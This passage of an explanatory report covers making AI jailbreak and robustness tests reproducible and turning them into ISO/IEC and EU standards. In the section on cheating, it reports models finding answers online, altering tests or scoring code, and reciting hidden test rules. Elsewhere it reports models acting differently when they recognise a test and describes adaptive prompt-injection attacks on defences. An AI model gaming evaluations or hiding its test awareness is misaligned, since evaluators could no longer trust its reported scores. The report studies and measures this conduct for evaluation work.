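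In a more extreme case, *GuardNet* (2026) reports that a published detector, protectai-v2, had a perfect F1 score of 1.000 on a test that overlapped with public data and 0.000 on 200 unseen items. F1 combines the share of harmful items a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, so a score of zero means it caught none. This comparison has a similar weakness, because the detector's makers built it to find prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in the text a model reads, and the unseen items were mostly plain requests. That difference probably explains some of the drop.

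The best comparison uses new items that differ as little as possible from the old ones. MaxxBench, a benchmark by Lo and Lo, takes 89 programming tasks and slightly alters the requirements or the starting code. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison and found that the success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0% for Kimi K3.1 Pro and from 75.8% to 62.5% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Some of the altered tasks may simply be harder, so the drop can't be attributed entirely to tuning to the original tasks.

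A filter trained on part of each dataset and tested on the rest can do well by recognising which dataset a prompt came from, without learning what makes a prompt malicious. Developers can check for this themselves by leaving whole datasets out of training and testing on those. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) does this with 17 datasets. Six contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a filter that recognises one of these 11 datasets can classify its prompts correctly.

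An attacker who studies a particular defence is a harder test than any list of new prompts. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), attackers adapted their methods to 12 published defences. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

### Cheating

Some models score well in ways that the test's writers did not intend. Testers cannot see this from the final score, so they have to check the record of what the model did.

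CAISI, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its records of agents working on the 40 Cybench tasks. It found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a task by finding the answer or a walkthrough online, one such case for o3, an older OpenAI model, and none for the other models it checked. Four cases would change a success rate only slightly, but the number could grow as agents get better at searching. CAISI's other example is SWE-bench Verified, in which agents fix bugs in public software. The maintainers have already fixed those bugs, so an agent may be able to look up the solution.

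CAISI also cites METR, which saw models alter the tests or the scoring code to raise their scores. How such attempts are scored can change a result by a factor of 24, as it did in METR's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol.

A model may also have learned a test's hidden scoring rules. Terminal-Bench gives an agent a task on a computer and scores the result with tests that the agent cannot see. Schaeffer and Räuker found that Kimi K3.1 stated rules from these hidden tests in 23% of its attempts, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When they edited a task to contradict such a rule, K3.1 kept following the old rule. *Benchleaking* reports a repeat of the experiment in which K3.1 Pro stated apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks and K3 on one.

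In one task, the agent had to harmonise a tune in the style of Bach. Kimi K3.1 Pro listed the exact ranges for the four voices that the hidden test checked, though the instructions gave none. Some of the nine cases may be false alarms, because a musician might guess conventional ranges and an automatic judge counted all the cases in the repeat. False alarms are less likely to explain the difference between the two versions of Kimi.

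CAISI suggests that evaluators check the records for cheating with the help of AI tools, close loopholes in the tasks, and agree for each benchmark on what agents may use. A standard can require these steps. It should list the permitted tools and websites, state how to score a run that breaks the rules, and require the laboratory to report the number of such runs. A chat model without tools has few ways to cheat in a jailbreak test.

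### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it detects a test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) summarises the recent evidence. Leading models can tell records of tests from records of ordinary use much better than chance. Models tend to refuse more often and get higher safety scores when their reasoning mentions that they are probably being tested. Other researchers changed how often a model complied with harmful requests by altering its internal representation of being in a test.

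The size of the effect is uncertain. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (August 2026) describes an experiment on reasoning in which a model had written that it seemed to be in a safety test. The model continued from that point with the sentence either kept or removed. Among continuations that did not return to the subject, the refusal rate was 3.94 percentage points higher when the sentence was kept. A sentence about a test of ability rather than safety made no significant difference. Continuations that return to the subject may differ in other ways from those that do not, so the paper cautions against a firm causal conclusion. Even with the sentence removed, the model brought up the test again in about 69% of continuations.

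Laboratories can measure how often a model's reasoning mentions a test and publish that share with the result. A low share is only weak reassurance, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Comparing refusal rates between answers that mention a test and answers that do not can mislead, since the most blatant requests probably look most like a test and also get the most refusals. A better check is to write some requests in two forms, one bare and one in a realistic conversation, and compare the results within each pair. The conversation may change how harmful the request seems, so people should check that both forms ask for the same thing.

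### Fixing the attacker's effort

Any list of attacks goes out of date. AutoAttack uses a fixed set of attacks on image classifiers, which worked well for a narrow class of models, but attackers of language models keep inventing new methods. A standard can stay useful for longer if it also specifies the attacker's knowledge and access, how much effort is allowed, and when the attacker must stop. Testers can then add new attacks under the same limits.

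*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), which concerns agents that use websites, gives a good example of such limits. It distinguishes these attackers:

| Attacker | Knowledge and access | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Non-adaptive | Does not know the defence and uses a fixed pop-up and web page | No queries for improving the attack |
| Adaptive | Queries the defended agent and sees its responses or the defence's explanations | Up to 10 rounds |
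| Transfer | Reuses pages that worked on another agent | No queries to the target |

A test that gives the attacker too small a budget can be useless for comparing defences. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li let a language model attack AI agents over several rounds and change its approach after seeing their responses. When they scored only the first round, the attack success rate was 0–1%, which is too low to show much difference between defences.

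The budget should include preparation. A laboratory that spends three months adapting its software to a defence and then sends 100 queries has made far more effort than one that sends 100 queries without preparing. The standard could allow preparation on other models only, or count every query to the tested defence from the first day. It should also state a stopping rule, for example "stop at the first confirmed success or after 100 queries, whichever comes first". Laboratories that record how many queries each success took can also show whether a defence delays attackers without stopping them.

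Under a fixed budget, an unchanged model's attack success rate can rise from one year to the next because attackers have improved. To compare a new model with an old one, the laboratory therefore has to run the new attacks on both.

### NIST's proof about fixed safeguards

Even extensive testing cannot show that a model will resist every attack. In June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof that, according to the agency, rules out any such guarantee. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026) considers guardrails, the rules and filters that block forbidden prompts, and adapts Gregory Chaitin's later form of an argument by the logician Kurt Gödel.

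The main version assumes prompts of any length and unlimited computing power. It also assumes that the policy forbids infinitely many prompts, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by adding a harmless sentence. A "checker" confirms a statement only if the statement is true and has a proof that the checker can verify. Vassilev then argues as follows:

1. Take a large number n and the statement "every program that outputs prompt x is longer than n bits".
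2. There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true for infinitely many forbidden prompts.
3. Suppose the checker could confirm the statement for one of them. A program could then search through all forbidden prompts and all proofs until it found that prompt, and output it.
4. This program would be short. If n is a million, it needs about 20 bits to store n, plus a fixed set of instructions that might take 10,000 bits. A program much shorter than n would have output x, which contradicts the statement.

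The checker can therefore never confirm the statement for any forbidden prompt, although it is true for infinitely many.

This unprovable truth is about the length of programs, not about harm. Vassilev concludes from it that some harmful prompts will evade any guardrail, but this does not follow. The theorem also applies to a filter that blocks every prompt, and no harmful prompt gets through that filter. Vassilev gives a second version for real models, which accept prompts of limited length. There are finitely many such prompts, so a complete list of the forbidden ones exists in principle, but nobody has the resources to go through them all.

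Another theorem, in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026), comes closer to the practical claim that fixed safeguards fail against determined attackers. It concerns a guardrail that inspects programs before an AI agent runs them. If danger depends on what a program does, no such guardrail can block every dangerous program while allowing every harmless one. It could still block every dangerous program by blocking many harmless ones too. The history of broken defences is probably better evidence for the practical claim than either theorem.

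NIST recommends that organisations search constantly for new attacks, update their guardrails, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly. The aim is to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have. The proof does not rule this out, because it does not include a method for finding a prompt that works.

Fixed tests are still useful for comparing models despite the proof. If one model has an attack success rate of 5% and another 20% under the same attacks and budget, that difference is real even if an unknown prompt would defeat both. Such a test measures how often attacks succeed and how much effort they take, which the proof does not address. The proof is, however, a reason not to treat a pass as a lasting guarantee, so a certificate should include the date and the version of the test.

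### Secret test data

Organisers can slow leaks and tuning by keeping the test items secret. NIST launched a programme that does this, AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July 2026. According to its road map (NIST, 2026), data providers submit a task and a dataset that others cannot access. Model providers submit models, which NIST tests in a sequestered environment, where developers cannot reach the test data. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, NIST treats the data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material.

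NIST's AITE programme began with three tests and results from one model. The *AITE Overview* lists the tests: controlling quantum dots, which are tiny semiconductor devices (641 trials), checking variants in the human genome (10,000 trials), and recognising public safety events in images (3,000 trials). Each has a versioned dataset, a public test plan and a stated measure of error. None tests robustness or security, but the same arrangement would suit a jailbreak test. NIST warns that results on so few tasks may not carry over to new data.

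Keeping test items secret prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in them. Chouldechova and colleagues had to read the requests to discover that some supposedly harmful ones were harmless. Outsiders also cannot judge whether the items resemble real attacks, whether the labels are right, or whether the organiser changed the set between two tests. They have to trust that no data provider shared its items with a favoured developer.

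An organiser that keeps the test items secret can still let outsiders partly check their quality. It could publish a specification that states how many requests there are on each subject, who wrote and checked them, and what counts as a harmful answer, and that includes a few examples that are not in the test. Independent reviewers could also read a random sample of the real items under a confidentiality agreement and publish the share that contain errors.

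The organiser can also publish a checksum of the file before the first test. When it later retires the items and releases the file, anyone can confirm that the file has not changed. With a separate checksum for each item, the organiser could release a few items early. It should add a secret random string to each item before calculating the checksum, so that nobody can use the checksum to confirm a guess. Checksums prove only that the items did not change, not that they are good test items.

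A shared test server is another partial remedy. Laboratories send their models or attack software to the server and get back scores, while the test items stay on the server. Every laboratory then uses the same files and the same judge, but their results are also subject to the same faults, so agreement between them is weak evidence of reproducibility.

A server also needs a limit on submissions. Without one, a developer could submit many versions of a model and publish the lowest attack success rate, which would probably be below the true rate by chance.

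Test requests are harder to keep secret when the model is hosted, because the laboratory has to send them to the developer's computers, where they may stay in the logs. The laboratory can ask the developer to promise in writing not to keep the requests or train on them, but it cannot easily check that the developer has kept this promise. It is safer to assume that a request is no longer secret once a hosted model has received it.

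### A maintenance routine

Singh names two tests, LiveBench and LiveCodeBench, that regularly add new questions to limit the effect of leaks. A standard jailbreak test also has to support comparisons over several years, so it could keep, say, 100 requests the same and replace another 100 every year. The laboratory would report results for the two sets separately.

Every result should include the version number of the test. In version 2.3, for example, the first digit could change when results are no longer comparable with earlier ones, such as when the procedure allows 100 attempts instead of 50. The second could change when the organiser replaces only the yearly requests. A public change log should explain each change. The AITE road map has a version number and a change log, but no rules for withdrawing a test.

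Before a new version replaces the old one, the organiser should run both on several reference models with different success rates. Suppose the results are these (the figures are invented):

| Reference model | Old version | New version | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8% | 11% | 0.35 |
| B | 16% | 22% | 0.39 |
| C | 40% | 49% | 0.37 |

The new version is harder on every model, but by 3, 6 and 9 percentage points, so adding a fixed number of points to old results would not convert them into new ones. The change in log-odds is nearly constant at about 0.37, which converts an old result of 25% to about 33% on the new version. This conversion is an estimate, because another model might respond differently to the new requests. Testing more reference models would check it better than repeating runs on the same ones.

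Reference models can also help reveal leaks and tuning. Suppose models that predate the first version of the test have a success rate of 16% on the core and 18% on the new requests. The two parts are then about equally hard for a model that cannot have trained on either. If a recent model has a rate of 4% on the core and 30% on the new requests, its developer has probably trained it on the core or something very like it. Smaller gaps could be due to chance, especially with only 100 requests in each part.

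This comparison works best if the same people write all the requests at the same time and choose at random which ones to hold back for later years. The core and held-back requests would then differ only by chance, unlike Young's public and new prompts. But requests written in 2026 may not reflect the attacks of 2029, so each year's set should also include some newly written ones.

The organiser should decide on the rules for withdrawal before anyone has a result to defend. They might look like this:

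| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| A secret request appears in public, or a model reproduces it | Withdraw the request and recalculate earlier results without it |
| A model does far better on the core than the reference models suggest | Publish only its result on the new requests, and investigate |
| More than a tenth of the core has leaked | Withdraw the core and start a new main version |
| Nearly all models score close to 0% or 100% | Retire that part, because it no longer separates them |
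| A new attack clearly beats the listed ones within the same budget | Add it to the next version and rerun the reference models |
| A request or the judge has a serious fault | Correct it, change the version number and publish both results |

The one-tenth limit is illustrative. Recalculating earlier results is possible only if laboratories kept their results for each request.

Old results should stay on record with their version and date, and with a note if the test has been withdrawn. The organiser should announce how long laboratories may keep using the old version, perhaps six months, and require them to state which version they will use before testing begins. Otherwise a developer could run both versions and publish the better result.

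## Turning a research method into a published standard

A laboratory could write and maintain this kind of jailbreak test without anyone's approval. But a buyer in another country would have no particular reason to ask for it, and another laboratory could publish a slightly different version the next day. A standards body gives a procedure a number, a fixed text and rules for changing it, so that a contract or a law can cite it in one line.

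Turning a research method into a published standard takes time because the standards body's members have to agree on the text. Croce and Hein published AutoAttack in 2020, and RobustBench adopted it the same year without a vote. In December 2025, ISO/IEC's draft on statistical tests of neural networks still let testers choose their own attack.

### From a paper to a proposal

Suppose a university team wants to standardise the specimen jailbreak procedure given earlier. The team has a paper describing the method, and code that runs on its own computers. Other laboratories need a reference implementation, a program that everyone accepts as following the written procedure correctly. To find gaps in the text, the team can ask a programmer who has never seen its code to write a second program from the text alone. The team then runs both programs on the dummy model, which returns stored answers.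 If the results differ and neither program has a bug, the programmers have interpreted the same instruction differently.

The team also needs trial data. A pilot with three or four laboratories would be too small to give a precise margin of error, but it would expose some unclear instructions before a committee debates them. A full interlaboratory trial can come later. ASTM, for example, lets a committee publish a method with a temporary error statement and add the trial figures afterwards.

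A university cannot normally submit a proposal to ISO. Countries take part through their national standards bodies, such as BSI in the United Kingdom, and each body runs committees of local experts that follow the international work. The team would have to join one of these committees and persuade it to put the proposal forward. The project starts if two-thirds of the participating countries that vote approve it and, in a large committee, at least five promise to supply experts. A proposal can therefore win the vote and still fail because too few experts have time to work on it.

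The team may find that a suitable draft already exists. *Review of EU and international standards* (Mavroyiannos, Gurov and colleagues, 2026) describes a systematic search by GuardAI, an EU-funded project on the security of AI that runs on devices in safety-critical settings. The project listed 886 documents from five technical committees, 734 published and 152 in draft. After checking titles and scopes and consulting its own experts, it kept 28 published documents as references and chose four drafts to try to influence. It considered each draft's stage as well as its subject, because outsiders can contribute only while the text is still open to changes.

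GuardAI runs for three years, about as long as an international standard usually takes to develop. If a project of that length waited for its final results before proposing a standard, it would have no money left to see the proposal through.

### Drafts, votes and three kinds of document

Once a project starts, a working group writes the draft and has to choose its verbs carefully. As Bisconti and Galisai explain, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. If the jailbreak procedure told laboratories that they "should" make 50 attempts per request, a laboratory could make 10 and still claim to have followed it.

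National bodies comment on the drafts, and the working group has to answer each comment. A draft international standard then goes to all of ISO's member countries for a 12-week vote. It passes if at least two-thirds of the committee's participating members vote in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. Abstentions aren't counted. If only 30 participating members vote, with 22 for and 8 against, the draft fails despite 73% support, because 27% of the votes are negative. A draft that passes with technical changes goes to a final eight-week vote.

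Committees can also publish documents that need less agreement. The times in the table are rough.

| | Technical report | Technical specification | International standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Information only | Requirements on a subject that is not yet settled | Requirements with broad agreement |
| Approval | Majority of the participating members that vote | Two-thirds of the participating members that vote | Two-thirds of those members, and at most a quarter of all votes against |
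| Time to develop | Often 18 to 24 months | Often 18 to 36 months | About 36 months |
| Review | No fixed date | After three years | After five years |

In the ISO/IEC 24029 series on neural networks, Part 1 is a technical report and Part 2 is an international standard. A technical specification would suit the jailbreak procedure best because it can contain requirements, which the committee can correct at an early review.

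A specification proposed in 2027 might be published in 2029 and come up for review in 2032. By then, an organiser who replaced some of the requests every year would have done so several times. The specification should therefore fix the steps, the attacker's budget, the scoring rules and the rules for new versions, and leave the requests and the list of attacks in a separate file that someone else maintains. ISO already does this with currency codes. ISO 4217 sets the rules, and a maintenance agency updates the list of codes without another member vote on the standard.

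A list of attacks would cause more disputes than a list of currencies, because adding a stronger attack can make a product fail a test it passed the year before. The specification would have to state who may add an attack, what evidence they need and how a developer can object.

### The ISO/IEC 42119 series

SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI, is producing a series on testing AI systems. Four parts of the series relate to robustness and security, and all four are technical specifications.

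| Part | Subject | Status | What it provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Overview of testing AI systems | Published in 2025 | Requirements for test processes and documents |
| 3 | Verification and validation analysis | 2026 draft | Approaches and guidance |
| 7 | Red teaming | Approved project in January 2026 | Guidance for all types of AI system |
| 8 | Systems that generate text from prompts | Approved project in January 2026 | Planned requirements and guidance, without test quantities |

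None of these parts specifies a procedure that two laboratories could run and expect to get the same result. The unpublished parts may have since moved to a different stage, so anyone who wants to comment on a draft can first check its status in ISO's catalogue.

The specification in Part 2 supplied the levels of testing in the first section. According to SGS's *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026), it shows how to apply the existing ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 software testing standards to AI. SGS, which sells testing and certification, calls the series groundbreaking but describes Part 2 as an overview that prepares for more specialised guidance.

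Part 3 is the unfinished part closest to publication. Its scope includes formal methods, simulation and evaluation, and covers an AI system's other components as well as the AI (ISO/IEC, 2026). The draft's number, 42119-3.2, suggests that the committee had to put it to a second vote.

Part 7 entered the work programme on 15 April 2025, and SGS still listed it at an early stage nine months later. ISO/IEC (2025) plans for it to cover terminology, attack routes, planning and the reporting of findings, in "technology-agnostic guidance" for every type of AI system. A document this broad can hardly set an attack budget, because a sensible number of queries for an image classifier would make no sense for an agent that books travel.

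Singapore proposed Part 8, and delegates discussed it at SC 42's meeting there in April 2026. SmartCitiesWorld reports that the proposal builds on work by the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority, including a testing toolkit and a starter kit for applications based on language models. Part 8 is the most relevant part for jailbreak tests because it covers both benchmarks and red teaming for systems that take and produce text. It limits red teaming to attacks through prompts and leaves out data poisoning and model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs private training data from a model's outputs.

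The proposal's method conflicts with its aims. ISO/IEC says Part 8 is needed because today's assessments are inconsistent with one another, and expects standardisation to make results reproducible and comparable. But the planned specification is qualitative and does not set quantities such as a minimum number of prompts. One laboratory could then make a single attempt at each request while another made 50, which was the main difference between the tests that produced the 31% and 83% results for Llama 2.

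One reason to leave the numbers out is that the right number of prompts depends on how rare a failure the buyer worries about. Another is that a number that suits the models of 2026 might be far too small by 2029. Part 8 could still help a good deal if it required every laboratory to report its number of attempts, its judge and its settings, because readers could then at least see which results they cannot compare. A separate document could later set fixed quantities using Part 8's vocabulary.

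### What European law asks for

In the EU, tests of robustness have legal consequences. Article 15 of the AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life cycle. High-risk systems include many used in healthcare, education, employment and law enforcement. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and must withstand attempts by outsiders to exploit their weaknesses. The Act lists data poisoning and adversarial examples among the attacks to guard against, but it specifies no attack method, attack budget or pass mark. Owotogbe and colleagues note that a provider that breaches its obligations may be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

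Harmonised standards are meant to supply the missing detail. The European Commission requests them from the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, whose joint committee on AI, JTC 21, has more than 300 experts from over 20 countries. The committee drafts a standard with an annex that matches its requirements to provisions of the law, and independent consultants appointed by the Commission check the match. National bodies then comment and vote. The standard gains special legal effect only when the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Providers who follow it can then claim a presumption of conformity, so they no longer have to defend a method of their own. Bisconti and Galisai warn that a vague annex weakens the presumption and makes lawsuits more likely.

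*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC, known as M/593, calls for concrete, verifiable specifications, including testing procedures. Where no single method can suit every purpose, the standards should at least offer a range of technical options and explain how to apply them.

CEN and CENELEC were supposed to finish the standards by 30 April 2025. Later that year, Tamponi and colleagues counted 15 published standards and 25 ongoing activities, and gave early 2026 as the new completion date. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC agreed to speed up the most delayed drafts, partly by letting a draft skip the final vote if the earlier vote was positive.

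CEN and CENELEC may publish a document that the Commission has not cited, so a provider should look for the citation in the Official Journal before relying on any of these documents. The European version of ISO/IEC 24029-1, on neural networks, is a technical report. Technical reports contain no requirements, so following it cannot give a provider a presumption of conformity, although Tamponi and colleagues call it a harmonised standard for robustness.

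General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, come under separate rules, and the Commission published a voluntary code of practice for their developers in July 2025. Under the code, evaluations of models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, should be valid and reproducible. Reproducible evaluations give consistent results under the same conditions with the same data, computer code and methods, and successful repetition by an independent party counts as evidence of this.

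This is closer to rerunning an experiment than to measuring agreement between laboratories, as ISO does. The code of practice does not specify how closely two laboratories' results should agree, but it encourages developers to keep and share what a second laboratory would need to repeat a test. Most developers have not done this for their published results.

### General or sector-specific standards

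Providers of medical software and recruitment software both have to meet Article 15. The EU could give them the same robustness standard or write one for each sector.

The Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, favours a small number of general standards, with sector-specific additions only where strictly necessary. Fewer documents are easier to maintain and keep consistent. Laboratories can buy one set of tools and train staff once, and a buyer can compare products that several industries use. The centre also wants the general standards to be clear and prescriptive enough to apply to specific uses. Tamponi and colleagues think it is hardly feasible for standards to be both this general and this prescriptive.

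Two studies tested the robustness of image classifiers that detect disease. Both classifiers were neural networks of the same broad type, and both studies measured how well the model separated images with and without the disease, before and after a change to the test images. The first classifier detected kidney cancer in images of stained tissue, and researchers attacked it with six methods, including AutoAttack, at three strengths each. The second detected signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays. Researchers trained it on images from a hospital in Shenzhen, then tested it on images from the United States to see whether it would work on a different population. Either test would have satisfied a general instruction to "test robustness" for either model.

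The comparison is weaker evidence than Tamponi and colleagues take it to be. An attacker could tamper with an X-ray as well as a tissue slide, and the cancer model will also be used on patients unlike those in its training data. The two research groups may have been interested in different questions. Both tests are also general methods, so AutoAttack works the same way on a tissue slide as on a CIFAR-10 picture, although the permitted change may have to differ. Which tests to require, how strong to make them and what result is good enough depend on the sector.

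Tamponi and colleagues propose a standard with several layers:

1. General standards set the principles, vocabulary and minimum evidence.
2. Standards for each domain list the changes that its systems are likely to meet. Providers narrow the list according to the use, the data and the type of model.
3. A public repository, which the European standards organisations would maintain, recommends tests, measures and benchmarks for each risk and states their limits. Providers can add their experience and suggest new methods between official updates.
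4. The repository also points to regulatory sandboxes, in which authorities let providers test systems under nearly real conditions.

The repository is the most useful of these ideas, since a standard takes years to revise and a benchmark can go out of date within months. But if it offers five attacks for the same risk, a provider can choose the one that its model resists best. Tamponi and colleagues point out that the EU's checklist for harmonised standards requires mandatory clauses that leave no room for arbitrary choices, and a choice of methods would be hard to reconcile with that rule. Under their proposal, contributions from providers would also be for information only, so a provider that used a new method from the repository could not claim a presumption of conformity. They want an exhaustive list of possible changes for each domain, but accept that nobody can identify every risk.

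Bisconti and Galisai avoid some of these problems by separating tests from pass marks. Their general standards define families of tests, and a "profile" for each sector adds the operating conditions and thresholds. In their example, a profile for software that helps decide which patients need urgent care could take tests from the general robustness standard and require a minimum sensitivity (the share of ill patients it detects) for a stated range of disease rates. A rail profile could use the same tests with different limits, so laboratories would keep their tools and skills.

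A general standard can define the tests while sector profiles set the thresholds, as ASTM has long separated test methods from specifications. This works only if the general standard defines each test exactly. If it names only a family of tests, such as "adversarial testing", two sector profiles could set thresholds of 5% and 10% for results that nobody can compare.

A profile also needs people who understand both layers. Bisconti and Galisai worry that the sector authority and the digital technology authority may each assume the other is checking a particular risk.

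### NIST's tailored assessments

NIST has gone further towards tailoring assessments to each organisation. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes AI 200-2, a draft that NIST published for comment in August 2026. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. An organisation starts from its own objectives and follows four stages to build an assessment, called a TEVV-Athlon. The AI system goes through a set of "events", which, together with measuring tools, produce data on "blocks". The blocks correspond to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) presents this as an alternative to "one-size-fits-all tests".

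If a hospital and a bank test the same chat model, the hospital might care about wrong doses and leaks of patient records, and the bank about fraud. Neither would learn much from a single jailbreak score, especially if most of the test's requests concern weapons or hate speech. A tailored assessment could also include staff and working practices, which a component test leaves out.

But if the hospital and the bank each write their own events, neither can use the other's results, and the developer needs a new test for every customer. A developer with many customers could also publish only the assessments that went well. Analysis Group's *Affiliate Lee Tiedrich Charts a Path Toward Closing the AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) summarises a five-step plan by Tiedrich that includes balancing standardisation with customisation. That aim is reasonable, but it does not settle where the balance lies.

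The events in a TEVV-Athlon could be standardised like the high jump, which has the same rules in the decathlon and the heptathlon. If each event were a standard procedure with a known margin of error, organisations could choose their own events and still compare results on the ones they shared. Customers would have to write only the events that nobody had standardised. NIST designed its framework to be adaptable, so it may well allow this. The comment period closed on 6 October 2026, and the final text may differ from the draft.

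### Who can do which part of the work

No single kind of organisation is well placed to take a method all the way from an idea to a standard.

| Organisation | Well placed to | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | Invent methods, find faults in existing tests and publish data | Short grants and staff who move on |
| National institutes | Run trials, hold secret test items and get access to unreleased models | Government priorities and developers' cooperation |
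| Consortia | Build a working test quickly and update it often | Members may sell the products under test |
| Formal committees | Approve a fixed text that contracts and laws can cite | Slow decisions and no laboratories of their own |

Universities have found most of the faults so far, and did much of the work that exposed inflated robustness figures. Their independence is valuable in a committee, where most other experts have employers with a stake in the result. National institutes are better at long, routine jobs such as keeping a reference model unchanged for ten years. They also work across borders. UK AISI reports that the international network of institutes plans to agree on further practices, particularly for testing agents, and considers continued coordination with standards bodies part of its purpose.

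In October 2025 MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, released version 0.5 of a jailbreak benchmark as part of its AILuminate series. The benchmark measures how safely a system answers hazardous requests sent plainly, and how safely it answers the same kind of requests sent as known jailbreaks. The drop in safety from the first to the second is called the "resilience gap". Because a consortium can set the same requests, attacks and judge for everyone and run the tests itself, the results are far easier to compare than those from separate papers.

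The resilience gap, like any measure of how far a score drops, can make the safer of two systems look worse, so readers also need the two scores used to calculate it. If only one organisation has run a test, its result doesn't show how much another laboratory's would differ.

Smaller groups without formal status can standardise part of the testing process. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes how researchers in a workshop designed a shared file format for evaluation results. Each file records who produced the result and how, which model they tested and how they accessed it, the generation settings, and how to interpret the score. Testers can also include the model's answer to every prompt. The group refined the format through feedback from dozens of experts and open discussion online. If laboratories adopted it, readers would know where to find many of the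 temperatures and answer lengths that Reuel and colleagues found missing.

A file format is easier to agree on than a test because it does not make anyone's product look worse. A committee could later adopt a fixed version of the format for a standard's test reports.

### What experts already agree on

Knowing which practices experts already accept helps a committee draft a standard, and it can use a Delphi study to find out before drafting begins. Experts rate a list of statements separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and then rate the statements again. Because they do not meet in person, a senior or loud participant has less influence.

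The Evals-Consensus initiative used this method for AI evaluation. According to the *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest*, the initiative registered its protocol in advance and invited people from government, universities, industry and evaluation practice. The *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* reports that it then published guidance on how to construct, document, maintain, use and report evaluations, along with a public statement of support signed by people and organisations worldwide. A two-round Delphi study, apparently the initiative's, reached consensus on 27 of 32 evaluation practices.

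Reuel and colleagues describe a systematic review that also informed a Delphi study on evaluation standards. The reviewers used two people at each step to limit bias, but warned that relying on highly cited work could leave out newer or less popular views. A Delphi panel that starts from highly cited work may agree on what the field already does, including its flawed practices.

Owotogbe and colleagues distinguish robustness audits from tests. A test produces observations, while an audit judges whether all the evidence, including tests, logs and documents, supports a specific claim. For example, an audit might judge the claim that a classifier keeps a stated accuracy when its pictures contain a stated amount of noise, and the evidence about noise would not support a similar claim about fog.

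The researchers screened 2,890 records, kept 74 studies, and drew from them 43 requirements that any framework for such audits should meet. They then asked 128 practitioners to rate every requirement, which produced 5,504 ratings and 586 substantive comments. Practitioners agreed or strongly agreed in about 81% of the ratings. The researchers classed 41 requirements as strongly supported and the other two as supported.

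Because support was so even, the ratings are of little use to a committee deciding what to leave out. People readily agree that an audit should have a clear scope and good evidence, especially when agreeing commits them to nothing. The comments may be more useful. They led to changes in wording and to a 44th requirement, about outside components and suppliers, that was missing from the literature. This requirement, which the practitioners did not rate, would be relevant to a provider whose product depends on another company's hosted model.

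Owotogbe and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tried the requirements in a real audit. Neither a survey nor a Delphi study can show that a practice makes results more reproducible. A committee could use such studies to choose the headings of a standard, but it would need trial data to set the numbers under each heading.

### Obstacles, and some remedies

Researchers get more credit for a new attack than for showing that ten laboratories can run an old one and get results that agree. Such a trial may take a year, require dozens of people and produce a table of variances. Funders could pay for trials directly and count a standard as a result of the research. GuardAI's plan is a modest example, because its EU grant required the project to deliver a report reviewing standards.

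Committee work also favours large companies. An expert may have to attend meetings for three years. A company that sells AI can treat this as a business cost, whereas a university lecturer has to fit it around teaching. Company experts know how systems work in practice, and a standard written without them might be impossible to follow. But they have reasons to prefer flexible guidance to a fixed test that their company's product could fail. Travel grants for independent experts would help, and so would a rule requiring members to disclose who pays them.

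Many standards cost money to read. Tamponi and colleagues point out that copyright restricts access to the ISO/IEC report on neural networks, so researchers often use other definitions of robustness. Cost also keeps some students from checking standards for mistakes. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the public interest required disclosing four harmonised standards, most of them on toy safety, because they form part of EU law. That reasoning could cover harmonised standards for AI, but it would not make an ordinary ISO specification free. Working groups can reduce the problem by keeping the software, practice items and trial data outside the paid document.

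In 2025, NIST began a pilot of "zero drafts", which are meant to help standards work start faster and include more people. Testing and evaluation of AI is one of the subjects. NIST collects comments from anyone, so a small laboratory can contribute by email without joining a committee. NIST then writes a full first text and offers it to a standards body as the starting point for the usual drafting and voting.

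A zero draft does not shorten the later ballots, however, and members can still rewrite the text completely. Some countries may also be wary of a first draft from another government's agency. A zero draft for a jailbreak test would have a better chance of being adopted if it came with software that laboratories in several countries had already run, and with a record of how much their results varied.

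Standardising too much is also a risk. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), a paper on outside bodies that would assess AI systems, warns that a profitable testing industry could reduce evaluation to streamlined checklists without scientific rigour. It recommends separating criteria that testers can already measure well enough to verify from those that still lack a reliable method. A standards body would then define approved tests, report templates and acceptable ways to treat uncertainty.

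A committee could apply this division to each part of the jailbreak procedure. Checksums, seeds, the number of attempts and the report form could be requirements from the first edition. The judge and the definition of "harmful" would need trial results before becoming requirements. Until then, the document could label them provisional and require laboratories to publish their human checks. The requirements should not include a method for estimating how well an unknown future attacker would do.
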